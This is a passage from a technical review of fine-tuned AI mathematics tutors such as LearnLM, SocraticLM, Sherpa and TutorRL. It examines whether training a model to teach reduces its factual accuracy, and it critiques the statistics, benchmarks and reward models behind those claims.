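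Real tutoring sessions were less useful. The team paid educators to tutor learners by text chat and collected 100 transcripts. The tutors sometimes discussed their pay or the software, messages appeared out of order, and some educators did not teach well over chat. The team dropped this data from later versions. GuideLM's developers had a similar problem with forum answers and could keep only 21% of them.

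### What the benchmarks could miss

Google tested LearnLM-Tutor on the benchmarks it had used for Gemini 1.0, with the same set-up. These benchmarks included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The tutor matched its base model's results, scoring 0.72 on MMLU and 0.33 on MATH, so the fine-tuning does not seem to have harmed its ability to solve problems.

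Jurenka and colleagues warn that matching scores are necessary but not sufficient to show that fine-tuning preserved accuracy. The benchmarks use few-shot prompts, which place several solved questions before the new one. These prompts contain no student or lesson, so they resemble the base model's original training text more than a tutoring conversation, and they may bring back the base model's behaviour. An inaccuracy that arises only during tutoring would then not show up in the scores.

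The scores fit this explanation. A model that kept its tutoring habits during the test would probably have answered some questions with hints and lost marks. LearnLM-Tutor did not lose any, which suggests that the solved examples switched those habits off.

### Checking replies one at a time

The team measured accuracy during tutoring using conversations in which learners spent 45 minutes discussing an educational video with one of the two tutors. One group of raters removed gibberish and toxic messages. Another group identified messages that made factual claims a web search could check. Subject experts then searched for each claim and recorded the URL of a source. At least three people rated each conversation, whereas the GuideLM study apparently had one rater for each explanation.

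In all, 194 people gave 39,128 ratings of 1,330 replies, but only 564 of these (42%) reached the final step. The experts rated them as follows.

| Rating | LearnLM-Tutor (229 replies) | Prompted Gemini 1.0 (335 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verified | 213 (93.0%) | 320 (95.5%) |
| Partially verified | 9 (3.9%) | 7 (2.1%) |
| Incorrect | 6 (2.6%) | 5 (1.5%) |
| Unverified | 1 (0.4%) | 3 (0.9%) |

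Jurenka and colleagues report 93% for the tutor and 96% for the base model, with p = 0.13. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally accurate. Since it is above the usual threshold of 0.05, they describe the difference as not significant.

A confidence interval shows how large the loss could be. The counts put the gap at 2.5 points, slightly less than the rounded percentages suggest. The 95% margin of error is

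1.96 × √(0.930 × 0.070/229 + 0.955 × 0.045/335) ≈ 0.040

The true loss could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 points (a small gain) to 6.5 points. These counts give a p-value of about 0.22, not 0.13. Leaving out the four unverified replies gives 0.13, so the team probably excluded them from the test. Without those replies, the gap is 3.0 points, with a range from −0.8 to 6.8.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the tutors were equally accurate. A true loss of 5 points would fit the data as well as no loss, because both are 2.5 points from the gap the experts found. The share of replies not fully verified rose from 4.5% to 7.0%, an increase of more than half. It would have had to reach about 11% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise. Detecting a true gap of 2.5 points equally reliably would have taken about 1,300 factual replies from each tutor.

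The result is still evidence against a large loss of accuracy. GuideLM's explanations contained inaccuracies 19 to 25 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's. The two studies used different measures, but a loss that large would have been obvious in Google's data.

The calculation treats the 564 replies as independent, although they came from only 77 conversations. A tutor that gets a concept wrong may repeat the mistake within a conversation. Even a correlation of 0.1 between replies in the same conversation would widen the margin of error from 4.0 to about 5.1 points.

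The way the team counted errors could also hide a loss of accuracy. LearnLM-Tutor's messages averaged 298 tokens and Gemini's 423, so each of the tutor's replies had fewer chances to contain a mistake. If the factual replies differed in length by the same proportion, the tutor had about 2.2 times as many faulty replies per thousand tokens as Gemini. Checking also required a web search, and no website can confirm that a student forgot to multiply the second term in a bracket. False statements about the student's own work, which matter a great deal in tutoring, therefore probably went unchecked.

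The comparison also mixed the effects of training and prompting. Gemini 1.0 received a published tutoring prompt, while LearnLM-Tutor received one that Google had designed to work with the fine-tuning data. The topics differed too. In the wider set of such conversations that learners rated, 22 of LearnLM-Tutor's 49 were about mathematics, compared with 15 of Gemini's 53. These differences could have raised or lowered the measured loss of accuracy.

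A separate group of educators compared whole conversations with the two tutors and had no preference on accuracy. They significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on the other four questions, which included overall teaching and how well the tutor helped the student. Educators judging a long conversation as a whole are less likely to notice occasional errors than experts who look up each claim, so the educators' verdict on accuracy adds little to the experts' ratings.

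### Accuracy across five versions

LearnLM-Tutor was the last of five versions. The first four were based on PaLM 2, an older Google model. For each version, Jurenka and colleagues report an expert rating of accuracy and the learners' impression of how often the tutor was correct, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Base model | Tutoring data | Accuracy, experts | Correctness, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
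| M0 | PaLM 2 | Human sessions | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| M1 | PaLM 2 | Human sessions, role-play | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| M2 | PaLM 2 | Role-play, GSM8K, a tenth of the golden conversations | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| M3 | PaLM 2 | Role-play, GSM8K, golden conversations, most of the safety data | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| M4 (LearnLM-Tutor) | Gemini 1.0 | Role-play, GSM8K, golden conversations with extra weight, safety data | 0.93 | 0.83 |

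Accuracy rose by 12 points between M1 and M3, which used the same base model. Between these versions, the team removed the human sessions and added the converted mathematics problems and the golden conversations. This is what one would expect if correct examples make a tutor more accurate, but the evidence is only suggestive because the team also changed the versions and proportions of the data sets and reported no sample sizes for these ratings. The team also reported no accuracy rating for PaLM 2 itself, so the first four versions could all have been less accurate than their base model, or all more accurate.

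M4 differed from M3 mainly in its base model, and accuracy rose by another 8 points. A developer who compared only the old tutor with the new one would have seen a clear improvement, even if fine-tuning had made the new tutor less accurate than Gemini 1.0.

The learners' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Learners gave M0 0.82 for correctness and M4 0.83, although the experts rated M4 19 points higher. M3, the most accurate of the PaLM 2 versions, received the learners' lowest score.

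### Mixing teaching data into Gemini's own training

Jurenka and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal might be future versions of Gemini that could teach well when asked, rather than a separate tutor. By the end of the year, Google had changed its method accordingly. In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) mixed the teaching data into Gemini's usual fine-tuning instead of adding a round of tutoring examples afterward. They included the data in supervised fine-tuning, the training of a reward model (a model that scores replies) and reinforcement learning.

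Mixing tutoring examples with ordinary ones creates a conflict, because tutoring examples reward a hint where ordinary ones reward a direct answer. The team resolved it much as Liang and colleagues later did, by starting every tutoring conversation with a written instruction describing the teaching in it. Vague instructions did more harm than good, because the model learned to ignore any that did not help it predict the tutor's next reply. For the reward model, raters judged how well sample replies followed the instructions. The team found that reinforcement learning improved instruction following much more than supervised fine-tuning did.

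The LearnLM Team says that mixing lets a model learn to teach without losing its earlier reasoning, factuality or safety, a problem called "forgetting". This is plausible because ordinary factual questions stay in the training alongside the tutoring dialogues, but the team gives no figures to support it.

Their evaluation measured which model experts preferred. Educators played students in 49 scenarios, and a separate group of experts compared the conversations. The experts preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, with an average strength of 13%. This figure is an average of ratings on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons that LearnLM won. Both models received the same instructions, unlike in the earlier study, where a difference in prompts had complicated the comparison.

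The team published no separate accuracy rating comparing LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts rated 29 statements, one of which was that the tutor had made no inaccuracies, to the best of their knowledge. LearnLM scored highest on "almost all" of them, but the detailed results cover only five groups of teaching qualities, none of which includes the statement about inaccuracies. Jurenka and colleagues had asked directly which tutor was more accurate. The new list of questions omitted this but included one about which tutor followed its instructions better.

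A new accuracy check would have been useful because LearnLM's replies averaged 174 words, compared with 130 for its base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left more room for errors. LearnLM-Tutor's replies had been shorter than those of the model it was compared with. In a smaller study with medical students, nine physician educators also preferred LearnLM, but the team states that any real medical use would need a separate evaluation of accuracy.

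### The Eedi classroom trial

Google then tested LearnLM with school students on Eedi, an online mathematics platform used in hundreds of UK secondary schools. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a common misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which ran from May to June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

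When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The 91 students in the control group received a prewritten hint. The other 74 entered a chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Google fine-tuned this version of LearnLM from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

LearnLM drafted each message, and one of the 17 supervising tutors, all qualified teachers, approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. They changed the others mostly to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood, or to make the tone more natural.

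After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found factual errors in five, or 0.1% of all drafts. Three misstated the problem or the student's answer. In one, LearnLM told a student who had chosen option D, "Impossible", that their answer was "Certain". Another draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and the last had Chinese characters in an English sentence. The web searches in the 2024 study would probably have missed errors about the student's own answer.

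The true error rate was probably higher than 0.1%, because the review left out drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so errors they overlooked during the lesson were not counted. If 1% of the approved drafts had contained an error, the total would have been about 32 errors, or 0.9%. Experienced teachers reading one-line messages would have caught most obvious mistakes, but they were often busy with several students. When asked to name LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of them chose support for multiple students at once.

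The count also depended on what the reviewers called an error. They attributed 33.6% of the changes, or about 310 drafts, to a need for factual or contextual clarity, but classified only five drafts as wrong. Some of the other drafts may have been misleading without being false.

LearnLM also worked under conditions that made errors unlikely. For every problem, its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. The prompt also included instructions to write short messages, on one line where possible, and to ask one question at a time. The LearnLM Team and Eedi attribute part of its performance to these inputs and say that the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature. LearnLM's error rate is also not comparable with LearnLM-Tutor's 7%, because that figure covers only replies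 with checkable factual claims and includes claims that experts could only partly verify.

The trial compared LearnLM with human tutors and with hints, but not with its base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, under the same prompt. It therefore shows that a fine-tuned tutor can draft messages with few detected errors when it has the solution and a teacher checks its work, but not whether fine-tuning made those errors more or less common.

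The learning results also reflect the combined work of the model and a teacher, because students read only messages that a teacher had approved or corrected. After help from supervised LearnLM, students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4.

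### How Google trains its tutors in 2026

Google no longer appears to maintain a separate tutoring model. Its LearnLM Team reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (May 2025) that it had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Some of the teaching data had already gone into Gemini 2.0 by December 2024, according to *LearnLM*. The Eedi report (December 2025) advises anyone who wants to repeat the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LearnLM name was still in use in June 2026, when the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch described it in *Googleの汎用AI「Gemini」が教育現場で活躍* as the education model behind Gemini's tutoring.

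Judging from the reports of 2024 and 2025, Google probably still mixes teaching data into Gemini's general training, as it began to do in 2024. The details may have changed in newer Gemini models.

The change makes a loss of accuracy harder to detect, because the public no longer has access to a base model without the teaching data. The 2025 study instead compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 87.4%, on a test from the education non-profit Khan Academy in which models judge students' mathematics answers. It correctly identified 93.1% of the correct answers but only 80.1% of the wrong ones. Nobody can tell whether the teaching data raised or lowered these scores without a version of Gemini trained on everything except that data. Google could train one, though it would be expensive, but outside researchers could not.

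Many more students now use the result. In November 2026, Google announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to Google Classroom and Search (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). This Gemini feature asks students step-by-step questions instead of giving the answer. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the Classroom launch is worldwide, while the Search version is starting as a pilot in selected US schools. The low error rate from the Eedi trial may not carry over to these products, because students can ask about any subject and the model will often have no gold solution to work from.

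## SocraticLM in MathTutorBench: solving ability against teaching ability

SocraticLM, a tutor for school mathematics, and its base model can both be downloaded, so outside researchers can compare them, which they can't do with today's Gemini. MathTutorBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes both. SocraticLM solved fewer problems than its base model and was worse at judging, locating and correcting students' mistakes, but its replies scored much higher for scaffolding. The benchmark's developers saw this as part of a general trade-off between knowing a subject and teaching it. However, their table contains only this one pair of a tutor and its base model, and some of SocraticLM's lower scores may be due to how the benchmark grades answers.

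### Dialogues from a Dean, a Teacher and a Student

In *SocraticLM*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to train a tutor that uses questions to lead students to the answer. The newest dataset of conversations with human teachers had only about 3,000 examples, so they generated their own, SocraTeach, by having GPT-4 play three roles.

They started with word problems from GSM8K and MAWPS, a similar collection, and split each into guiding questions. In one problem, Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book yesterday and twice as many today, and she wants to read half of the rest tomorrow. The guiding questions ask how many pages she read today, how many she has read so far, how many are left and how many she should read tomorrow.

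The "Teacher" opens with the first of these questions. The "Student" answers according to one of six profiles. Five have a single weakness (understanding the problem, following instructions, calculating, knowing the material or wanting to learn), and the sixth has none. The Teacher then drafts a reply, which the "Dean" approves or rewrites before the Student sees it. In one dialogue, the Student guessed that Julie had read 12 pages today, and the Teacher's draft asked for 12 times 2. The Dean objected that this skipped the mistake and instead asked how many pages Julie would have read today if she had read 12 yesterday. The exchange continues until the Teacher ends the lesson. The team produced about 35,000 dialogues, averaging 5.28 rounds each.

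The Dean checks whether a reply is Socratic, clearly points out the student's mistake and sounds like a real teacher, but it has no separate instruction to check that the reply is true. The Dean is GPT-4, which recognised only 76% of students' wrong answers in the team's own test, so some errors probably got through.

The team added 22,000 single exchanges to cover replies that were rare in the dialogues: 10,000 wrong answers, 6,000 questions from students, 4,000 correct answers and 2,000 irrelevant remarks. They then fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

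In the team's own tests, the tutor became more accurate about students' work. It recognised 83% of wrong answers, compared with 18% for ChatGLM3-6B, and 98% of correct ones, compared with 87%. It explained 74% of students' questions satisfactorily, up from 46%. Each figure comes from 100 exchanges about problems held out of training, but the tutor had an advantage because the team generated these exchanges in the same way as the training data.

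When the team left the 4,000 exchanges with correct answers out of training, the tutor recognised only 58% of correct answers, far fewer than its base model. The remaining examples contained so many mistakes that the tutor learned to find them in correct work too.

### How the SocraticLM team preserved solving ability

Training on the teaching dialogues alone halved ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy on GSM8K. The team used three measures to prevent this. They trained the model on the dialogues first and then on ordinary problem-solving examples, with about one of these for every ten dialogue examples. They gave the two kinds of data different instructions. They also included a solved example in the prompt for some problems. The table shows solving accuracy with all three measures and with parts of the method removed.

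| Version | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, before fine-tuning | 62.4% | 79.8% |
| SocraticLM, all three measures | 60.6% | 81.4% |
| No problem-solving data | 31.2% | 70.1% |
| Both kinds of data mixed together | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| No separate instructions | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| No solved examples in prompts | 60.5% | 80.4% |

The full method kept nearly all of the model's solving ability, mainly because of the order of training and the separate instructions. The solved examples made almost no difference. Surprisingly, mixing the two kinds of data was worse than using no problem-solving data. Google's LearnLM Team took the opposite approach and mixed teaching data into Gemini's training, but that training also included much other data.

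These results provide little evidence about other kinds of mathematics, because the problem-solving examples came from GSM8K and MAWPS, which the team also used for testing. The comparison also lacks a version of ChatGLM3-6B trained only on the problem-solving examples. If that version had scored well above 62.4%, training on the dialogues would have lowered the score more than the table indicates.

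### The Qwen version of SocraticLM

The SocraticLM that other researchers can download is a different model. CogBase-USTC, which published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes it as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on SocraTeach. MathTutorBench evaluates this version, so the results for ChatGLM3-6B do not apply to it. The description mentions no problem-solving data, so it is unclear whether the developers repeated the three measures that had protected the first version.

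The new base model was also an unusual choice for a tutor. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is designed to solve mathematics problems, and Alibaba's Qwen team, which made it, does not recommend the series for anything else (Qwen, 2024).

### Seven tasks and a reward model

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) divides a tutor's work into three groups of tasks. For mathematical expertise, the model solves word problems and writes guiding questions. For understanding students, it judges whether a solution is correct, locates the first mistake and corrects it. For teaching, it writes the next reply in a conversation with a student, once with a simple prompt and once with a fuller one that describes good teaching. The teaching tasks also have a harder version with longer conversations.

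Most of the tasks have a known answer, but a teaching reply does not. To score replies, Macina and colleagues trained a small reward model on pairs of replies with the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

where x is the conversation, y_c the preferred reply, y_r the rejected one and r the score that the model gives a reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The margin m can demand a larger gap for pairs that differ more in quality, or it can be zero. With no margin, two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred reply is 3 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.05, and if it is 3 points behind, the loss is 3.05. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

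About 4,500 of the pairs came from replies that people had labelled on Maurya and colleagues' eight dimensions, and the preferred reply was the one with more of the desired traits. In another 3,600, the preferred reply was a human teacher's probing question and the other was a piece of the written solution.

The team tested the reward model on 482 replies by novice tutors, each paired with an expert teacher's improved version. It scored the expert's version higher in 84% of pairs. General-purpose LLM judges did so in less than 70%, even with detailed instructions, and reward models made for ordinary chat did only slightly better than guessing.

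A high score shows that a reply resembles good scaffolding, but not that it is true. The written solutions on the losing side of the training pairs were correct, so the reward model learned to mark down true statements that tell the student too much. One of the benchmark's examples shows the effect. Margaret needs 48 mini croissants at $8 a dozen, which costs $32, but a student doubles the number of croissants and gets $64. The reward model gave these scores:

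- −4.25 to a reply that confirmed the wrong answer
- −1.91 to a human teacher who correctly told the student almost the whole calculation
- 4.59 to a question from SocraticLM about the number of sandwiches, which the student had already worked out correctly
- 7.66 to a question from SocraticLM about how many croissants each sandwich needs, which goes straight to the mistake

The false reply scored lowest of the four, but a question about the wrong step still scored far above a correct explanation.

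### SocraticLM and its base model

Macina and colleagues gave every model the same prompts. For teaching replies, the table shows how often the reward model scored each model's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Task | Measure | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | SocraticLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | Correct final answers | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Writing guiding questions | Word overlap with reference questions | 0.35 | 0.32 |
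| Judging student solutions | F1 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Locating the first mistake | Micro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Correcting the mistake | Correct final answers | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Scaffolding, simple prompt | Win rate | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Scaffolding, longer conversations | Win rate | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Scaffolding, fuller prompt | Win rate | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The clearest loss is in solving. SocraticLM was wrong on 27% of problems, compared with 12% for its base model. The test has 1,319 problems, so the margin of error on this 15-point difference is about 3 points. Accuracy fell even though the training dialogues probably covered some of the test problems, since they drew on 8,800 GSM8K problems, the size of the whole collection including the test set. In a lesson, a tutor that has reached a wrong answer will guide the student towards it. Giving the tutor a gold solution, as Google did in the Eedi trial,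 would remove much of this danger.

A gold solution helps less when the tutor misjudges the student's work. In the case of the student who turned 3(x + 4) = 21 into 3x + 4 = 21 and got x = 17/3, a tutor that fails to judge the solution correctly says it is right and moves on. A tutor that fails to locate the mistake might ask about the subtraction, which was correct, and not mention the bracket. A tutor that fails to correct the mistake follows the student's reasoning and also arrives at 17/3.

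SocraticLM's score of 0.05 for judging solutions is an F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it calls a solution wrong and what share of the wrong solutions it catches. If the benchmark treats "wrong" as the category to detect, a score of 0.05 means that SocraticLM caught only about 3% of the wrong solutions. Half of the solutions in the test are wrong, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 0.67, the same as GPT-4o. The measure thus favors models that often call solutions wrong, and SocraticLM's score shows mainly that it hardly ever did so.

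SocraticLM may not have answered the question in some cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, tested a later tutor on MathTutorBench and changed the benchmark's scoring because the original rules could cut a reply off at a paragraph break. They also counted the last "yes" or "no" in a reply instead of the first, since a model may reason before it answers. A tutor that often asks questions would be especially likely to score poorly under the original rules.

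The result for locating mistakes supports the same conclusion. In this test, the model has to give the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if there is none. The test has 2,004 solutions, the same number as the judging test. If they are the same solutions, a model that always answered 0 would be right half the time. SocraticLM scored 0.39, so it must often have named a step, although it almost never called a solution wrong in the judging test. Whether it reported a mistake seems to have depended on how the question was asked.

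In the correction task, the model receives a conversation containing a student's wrong solution and must state the correct final answer. A tutor that replies with a hint gets no credit. Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, solved 91% of ordinary problems but only 19% of these, though it almost certainly could still do the arithmetic. Some of SocraticLM's fall from 0.49 to 0.23 may therefore come from a trained tendency not to state the answer.

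The gain in scaffolding is large but starts from almost nothing. A model trained only to solve problems nearly always gives the solution, so almost any practice in conversation would have helped. Even after SocraticLM was trained on SocraTeach, the reward model scored the human teacher's reply higher than SocraticLM's 61% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, a general model less than half the size and not trained specifically to teach, scored higher than the teacher 64% of the time.

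### Whether the trade-off is general

Macina and colleagues write that specialising a model for teaching "comes at the cost of solving ability", but their table shows no sign of a general trade-off between solving and scaffolding. The correlation between the two scores across the table's eight models is −0.06, and it rises to +0.33 without Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Eight models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

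Most of the comparisons in the table are also between unrelated models, so differences in size, age and training data could explain the scores as well as specialisation in teaching could. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model solved many more problems than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.91 against 0.70) but scaffolded about equally well (0.63 against 0.61).

Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro had the highest solving score (0.94) and tied for the highest scaffolding score under the simple prompt (0.64). It also kept its scaffolding score in longer conversations, where most general models did worse. So one model can be good at both solving and teaching. However, the table doesn't include its base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so we can't tell from it whether Google's training reduced the model's solving ability. The same is true of ScienceTutor, the third specialised tutor, whose base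 model is also missing.

### KMP-Bench and KMP-Pile

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, also reports a trade-off. Its benchmark, KMP-Bench, covers mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. In one part, a model continues a tutoring dialogue, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares the reply with a reference, using criteria for six teaching principles: challenge, explanation, modelling (showing how to do something), practice, questioning and feedback. The other part tests skills such as solving a series of increasingly hard problems and correcting a student's solution.

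They also created KMP-Pile, a set of 150,000 generated tutoring dialogues, and used it to train a tutor called KMP-LM-7B. The table shows its results alongside those of related models.

| Model | Solving | Correcting mistakes | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.0 | 73.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.1 | 52.3 | 23.6 |
| KMP-LM-7B | 77.5 | 63.4 | 37.0 |
| TutorChat-LLM | 57.7 | 48.5 | 31.9 |
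| MathChat-LLM | 53.5 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.2 | 89.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 83.2 | 81.0 | 30.8 |

The best evidence for a trade-off between solving and teaching comes from the two pairs of same-sized Qwen models. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematics specialist scored 1 point higher than the general model on solving and 27.5 points lower on teaching. These pairs show the effect of specialising in mathematics, so they do not establish that specialising in teaching makes a model worse at mathematics.

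KMP-LM-7B seems to show the contrary, since it beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on solving, correcting and teaching. But Shi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version without instruction training, rather than from the Instruct model, and trained it on KMP-Pile and 208,000 general conversations. Qwen's team made the Instruct model from the same version. The comparison is therefore between two ways of further training the same base model, and it shows that a tutor trained this way can solve problems about as well as a specialist. It is unclear how much KMP-Pile contributed, because there is no version trained on the general conversations alone.

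TutorChat-LLM and MathChat-LLM help fill this gap. Shi and colleagues trained them from the same starting model as KMP-LM-7B and for the same number of steps, but on two older sets of dialogues. Both scored about 20 points or more below KMP-LM-7B on solving. The choice of training data therefore made a much bigger difference than the decision to train on dialogues. Mixing different kinds of data did no visible harm to KMP-LM-7B, although it had gone badly for ChatGLM3-6B.

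KMP-LM-7B had some advantage on this benchmark because KMP-Pile came from nearly the same process as the test dialogues. Even so, its teaching score was well below that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. A developer who wanted a 7-billion-parameter tutor would have done better on teaching by using the general model without further training, although its solving score was 6.5 points lower.

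KMP-Bench's results for SocraticLM also contradict MathTutorBench's. On KMP-Bench, SocraticLM scored 18.5 for teaching, lower than the 23.6 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. (Shi and colleagues do not name the SocraticLM version, but it was presumably the released Qwen version.) SocraticLM was slightly ahead on questioning (27.3 against 25.5) but far behind on explanation (25.0 against 41.7) and modelling (21.0 against 34.5). MathTutorBench's reward model gives higher scores to questions and lower scores to telling, so its scores hardly reflect a loss of this kind. Whether SocraticLM became a better teacher depends on whether explaining counts as part of teaching.

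### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

A prompt can improve scaffolding as much as fine-tuning did for SocraticLM. With MathTutorBench's simple prompt, which asks for a useful and caring reply from an experienced teacher, GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.50. Its win rate rose to 0.82, the highest in the table, with a fuller prompt that tells the model to guide the student and ask probing questions, only one at a time. The model was probably GPT-4o mini, the only version of GPT-4o that the paper lists as tested. Because the prompt changed no weights, the model kept its underlying solving ability.

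The fuller prompt did not work for every model. SocraticLM stayed at 0.39, Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.64 to 0.63, and LearnLM-1.5-Pro gained only 4 points. Detailed instructions can replace training only if the model is able to follow them.

Macina and colleagues run a public leaderboard that accepts new models, and two teams published their own MathTutorBench results in the autumn of 2026. Liang and colleagues built the OmniEdu tutors, and Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to produce a tutor called Sherpa. Sherpa teaches a weak simulated student, and its reward is the improvement in the student's solve rate. Messages that reveal the final answer or ignore how the student prefers to learn never reach the student. The table shows both teams' win rates for scaffolding, which are best compared within each team because their scoring may differ.

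| Model | Tested by | Simple prompt | Fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 33.1% | 74.0% |
| Sherpa, trained from Qwen3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 72.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Xu and colleagues | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Liang and colleagues | 57.2% | 74.7% |
| OmniEdu-27B, trained from Qwen3.8-27B | Liang and colleagues | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Liang and colleagues | 10.5% | 60.0% |
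| Claude Opus 5 | Liang and colleagues | 87.9% | 78.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, the fuller prompt helped about as much as training, and combining the two helped more than either alone. For OmniEdu-27B, training added 21.5 points under the simple prompt but only 5 under the fuller one. A study that tests tutors only with a simple prompt will therefore exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score under the simple prompt likewise reflects its default style more than its ability to teach.

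Sherpa is also a cleaner test of the trade-off than SocraticLM, because Qwen3-8B is a general model and the researchers had fixed the scoring. Accuracy at solving problems did not fall (92.1% before training, 93.2% after). Judging solutions improved from 70.6% to 73.5%, and correcting mistakes improved from 74.8% to 77.0%. But accuracy at locating the first mistake fell from 37.1% to 30.3%, which is more than chance would explain with about 2,000 solutions. It also fell in every other version the team trained, in one case to 17.6%. Xu and colleagues call this a side effect of training for teaching, and a developer who tested only problem solving would have missed it.

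The training did have a benefit that a scaffolding score cannot measure. Simulated students solved 69.0% of the problems after lessons from Sherpa, compared with 48.6% after lessons from Qwen3-8B. However, Sherpa had been trained with similar students, and some of the test students had the same preferences as those in training. Students taught by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no such training, solved 70.1%. Gemini also solved 97.6% of MathTutorBench's problems and located 80.3% of the mistakes, so the strongest solver in that study was also among the best at teaching.

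Liang and colleagues' results are less informative about lost accuracy. They ran only the teaching tasks, so their scores do not show whether the OmniEdu tutors became worse at locating mistakes. Their training data also included material from Bridge and StepVerify, two of the collections behind MathTutorBench. They removed any examples that overlapped with the test, but the tutors were still trained on conversations of the same type, which probably raised their scaffolding scores.

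## TutorRL: reinforcement learning with a penalty for giving away answers

Researchers at ETH Zurich trained TutorRL, a mathematics tutor, through practice with a simulated student, much as Sherpa was trained a year later. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded the tutor when the student later solved the problem and penalised it for giving away the solution. The penalty sharply reduced answer leakage but also lowered the student solve rate. The versions they tested on standard benchmarks solved almost as many problems as the base model, but another version lost 8 percentage points on MathTutorBench. Neither the reward nor the evaluation directly checked whether the tutor's statements were true.

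### How a training dialogue works

The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model. Another general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the student, and its weights never changed. The problems came from Big-Math, a large public collection. The team kept only problems that had a single numerical answer and that the student model got right in 1% to 60% of attempts. They used 10,000 of these for training and 500 for testing.

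On average, the student model solved about 25% of these problems by itself, and the tutor solved 66% before training. The tutor did not receive a gold solution, so at the start of training it would have got about a third of the problems wrong if asked to solve them.

For each problem, training goes through five steps:

1. The software decides at random whether the student opens with an attempted solution or the tutor opens the conversation.
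2. The tutor and student exchange messages until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach 16 turns.
3. The student writes eight complete solutions with the dialogue still in view, and the software compares each final answer with the correct one.
4. A third model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judges the dialogue twice for leakage and twice for helpfulness. The dialogue passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.
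5. After eight separate dialogues about the same problem, the software compares their rewards and adjusts the tutor's weights.

The leakage judge rejects a dialogue if the tutor gives the answer at the start or works through the key steps without involving the student. The helpfulness judge mostly assesses style, checking for short messages, natural English and a student who does most of the talking. Neither judge's prompt includes the correct answer or an instruction to check the mathematics.

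### The reward

The reward for a dialogue is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

where r_sol is the share of the student's eight solutions that are correct, r_ped is 1 if the judges accept the dialogue and 0 if they reject it, and λ is the size of the penalty. (There are also small adjustments for formatting and length.)

Suppose λ is 0.75. In one dialogue the tutor only asks questions, the judges accept it, and the student then gets six of eight solutions right. The reward is 0.75 + (1 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.75. In another dialogue the tutor gives the solution, the judges reject it, and the student gets all eight right by copying. The reward is 1 + (0 − 1) × 0.75 = 0.25. Without the penalty, the second dialogue would have received a reward of 1, higher than the first.

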